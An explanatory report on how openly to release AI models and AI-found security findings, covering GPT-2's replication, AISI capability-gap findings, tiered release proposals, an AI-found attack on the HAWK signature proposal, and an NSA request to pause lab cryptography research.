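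The GPT-2 case also shows how quickly others can catch up. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the largest version, two recent graduates published their own copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing time. Delaying a release is more useful when the model is hard to copy. AISI reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in 2025. On that evidence, a company that withholds a model with dangerous hacking abilities gives the rest of the world a few months to prepare.

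Özcan and colleagues recommend a tiered system in which developers of riskier models must provide stronger evidence of safety before releasing the weights. At present, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases a similar one after hardly any testing. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, so the system would work only if the main developers in every country followed it.

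Better safeguards might allow more models to be open. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective, but that users might be able to restore the missing abilities with further training. The institute also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biology tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, withholding a tool will matter less if scientists have already published a paper explaining how it works.

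### Weaknesses in encryption

How openly to publish an attack can depend on who already uses the system it targets. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found the attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher. The designers of HAWK withdrew the proposal the next day. Publication did no obvious harm, because nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and it kept people from adopting a weak standard.

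It is much riskier to publish an attack on a system that millions of people depend on. Software researchers usually report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. But replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

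The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research, but not to handling the results carefully. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If foreign researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause would mostly delay the people trying to build stronger cryptography.

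The research can continue while its findings are restricted. Secrecy protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery, so its value depends on how much of the vulnerable encryption can be replaced before then. The engineers who would replace it can't start until someone tells them which systems are weak, and most of them don't work for either of the two companies or the agency.
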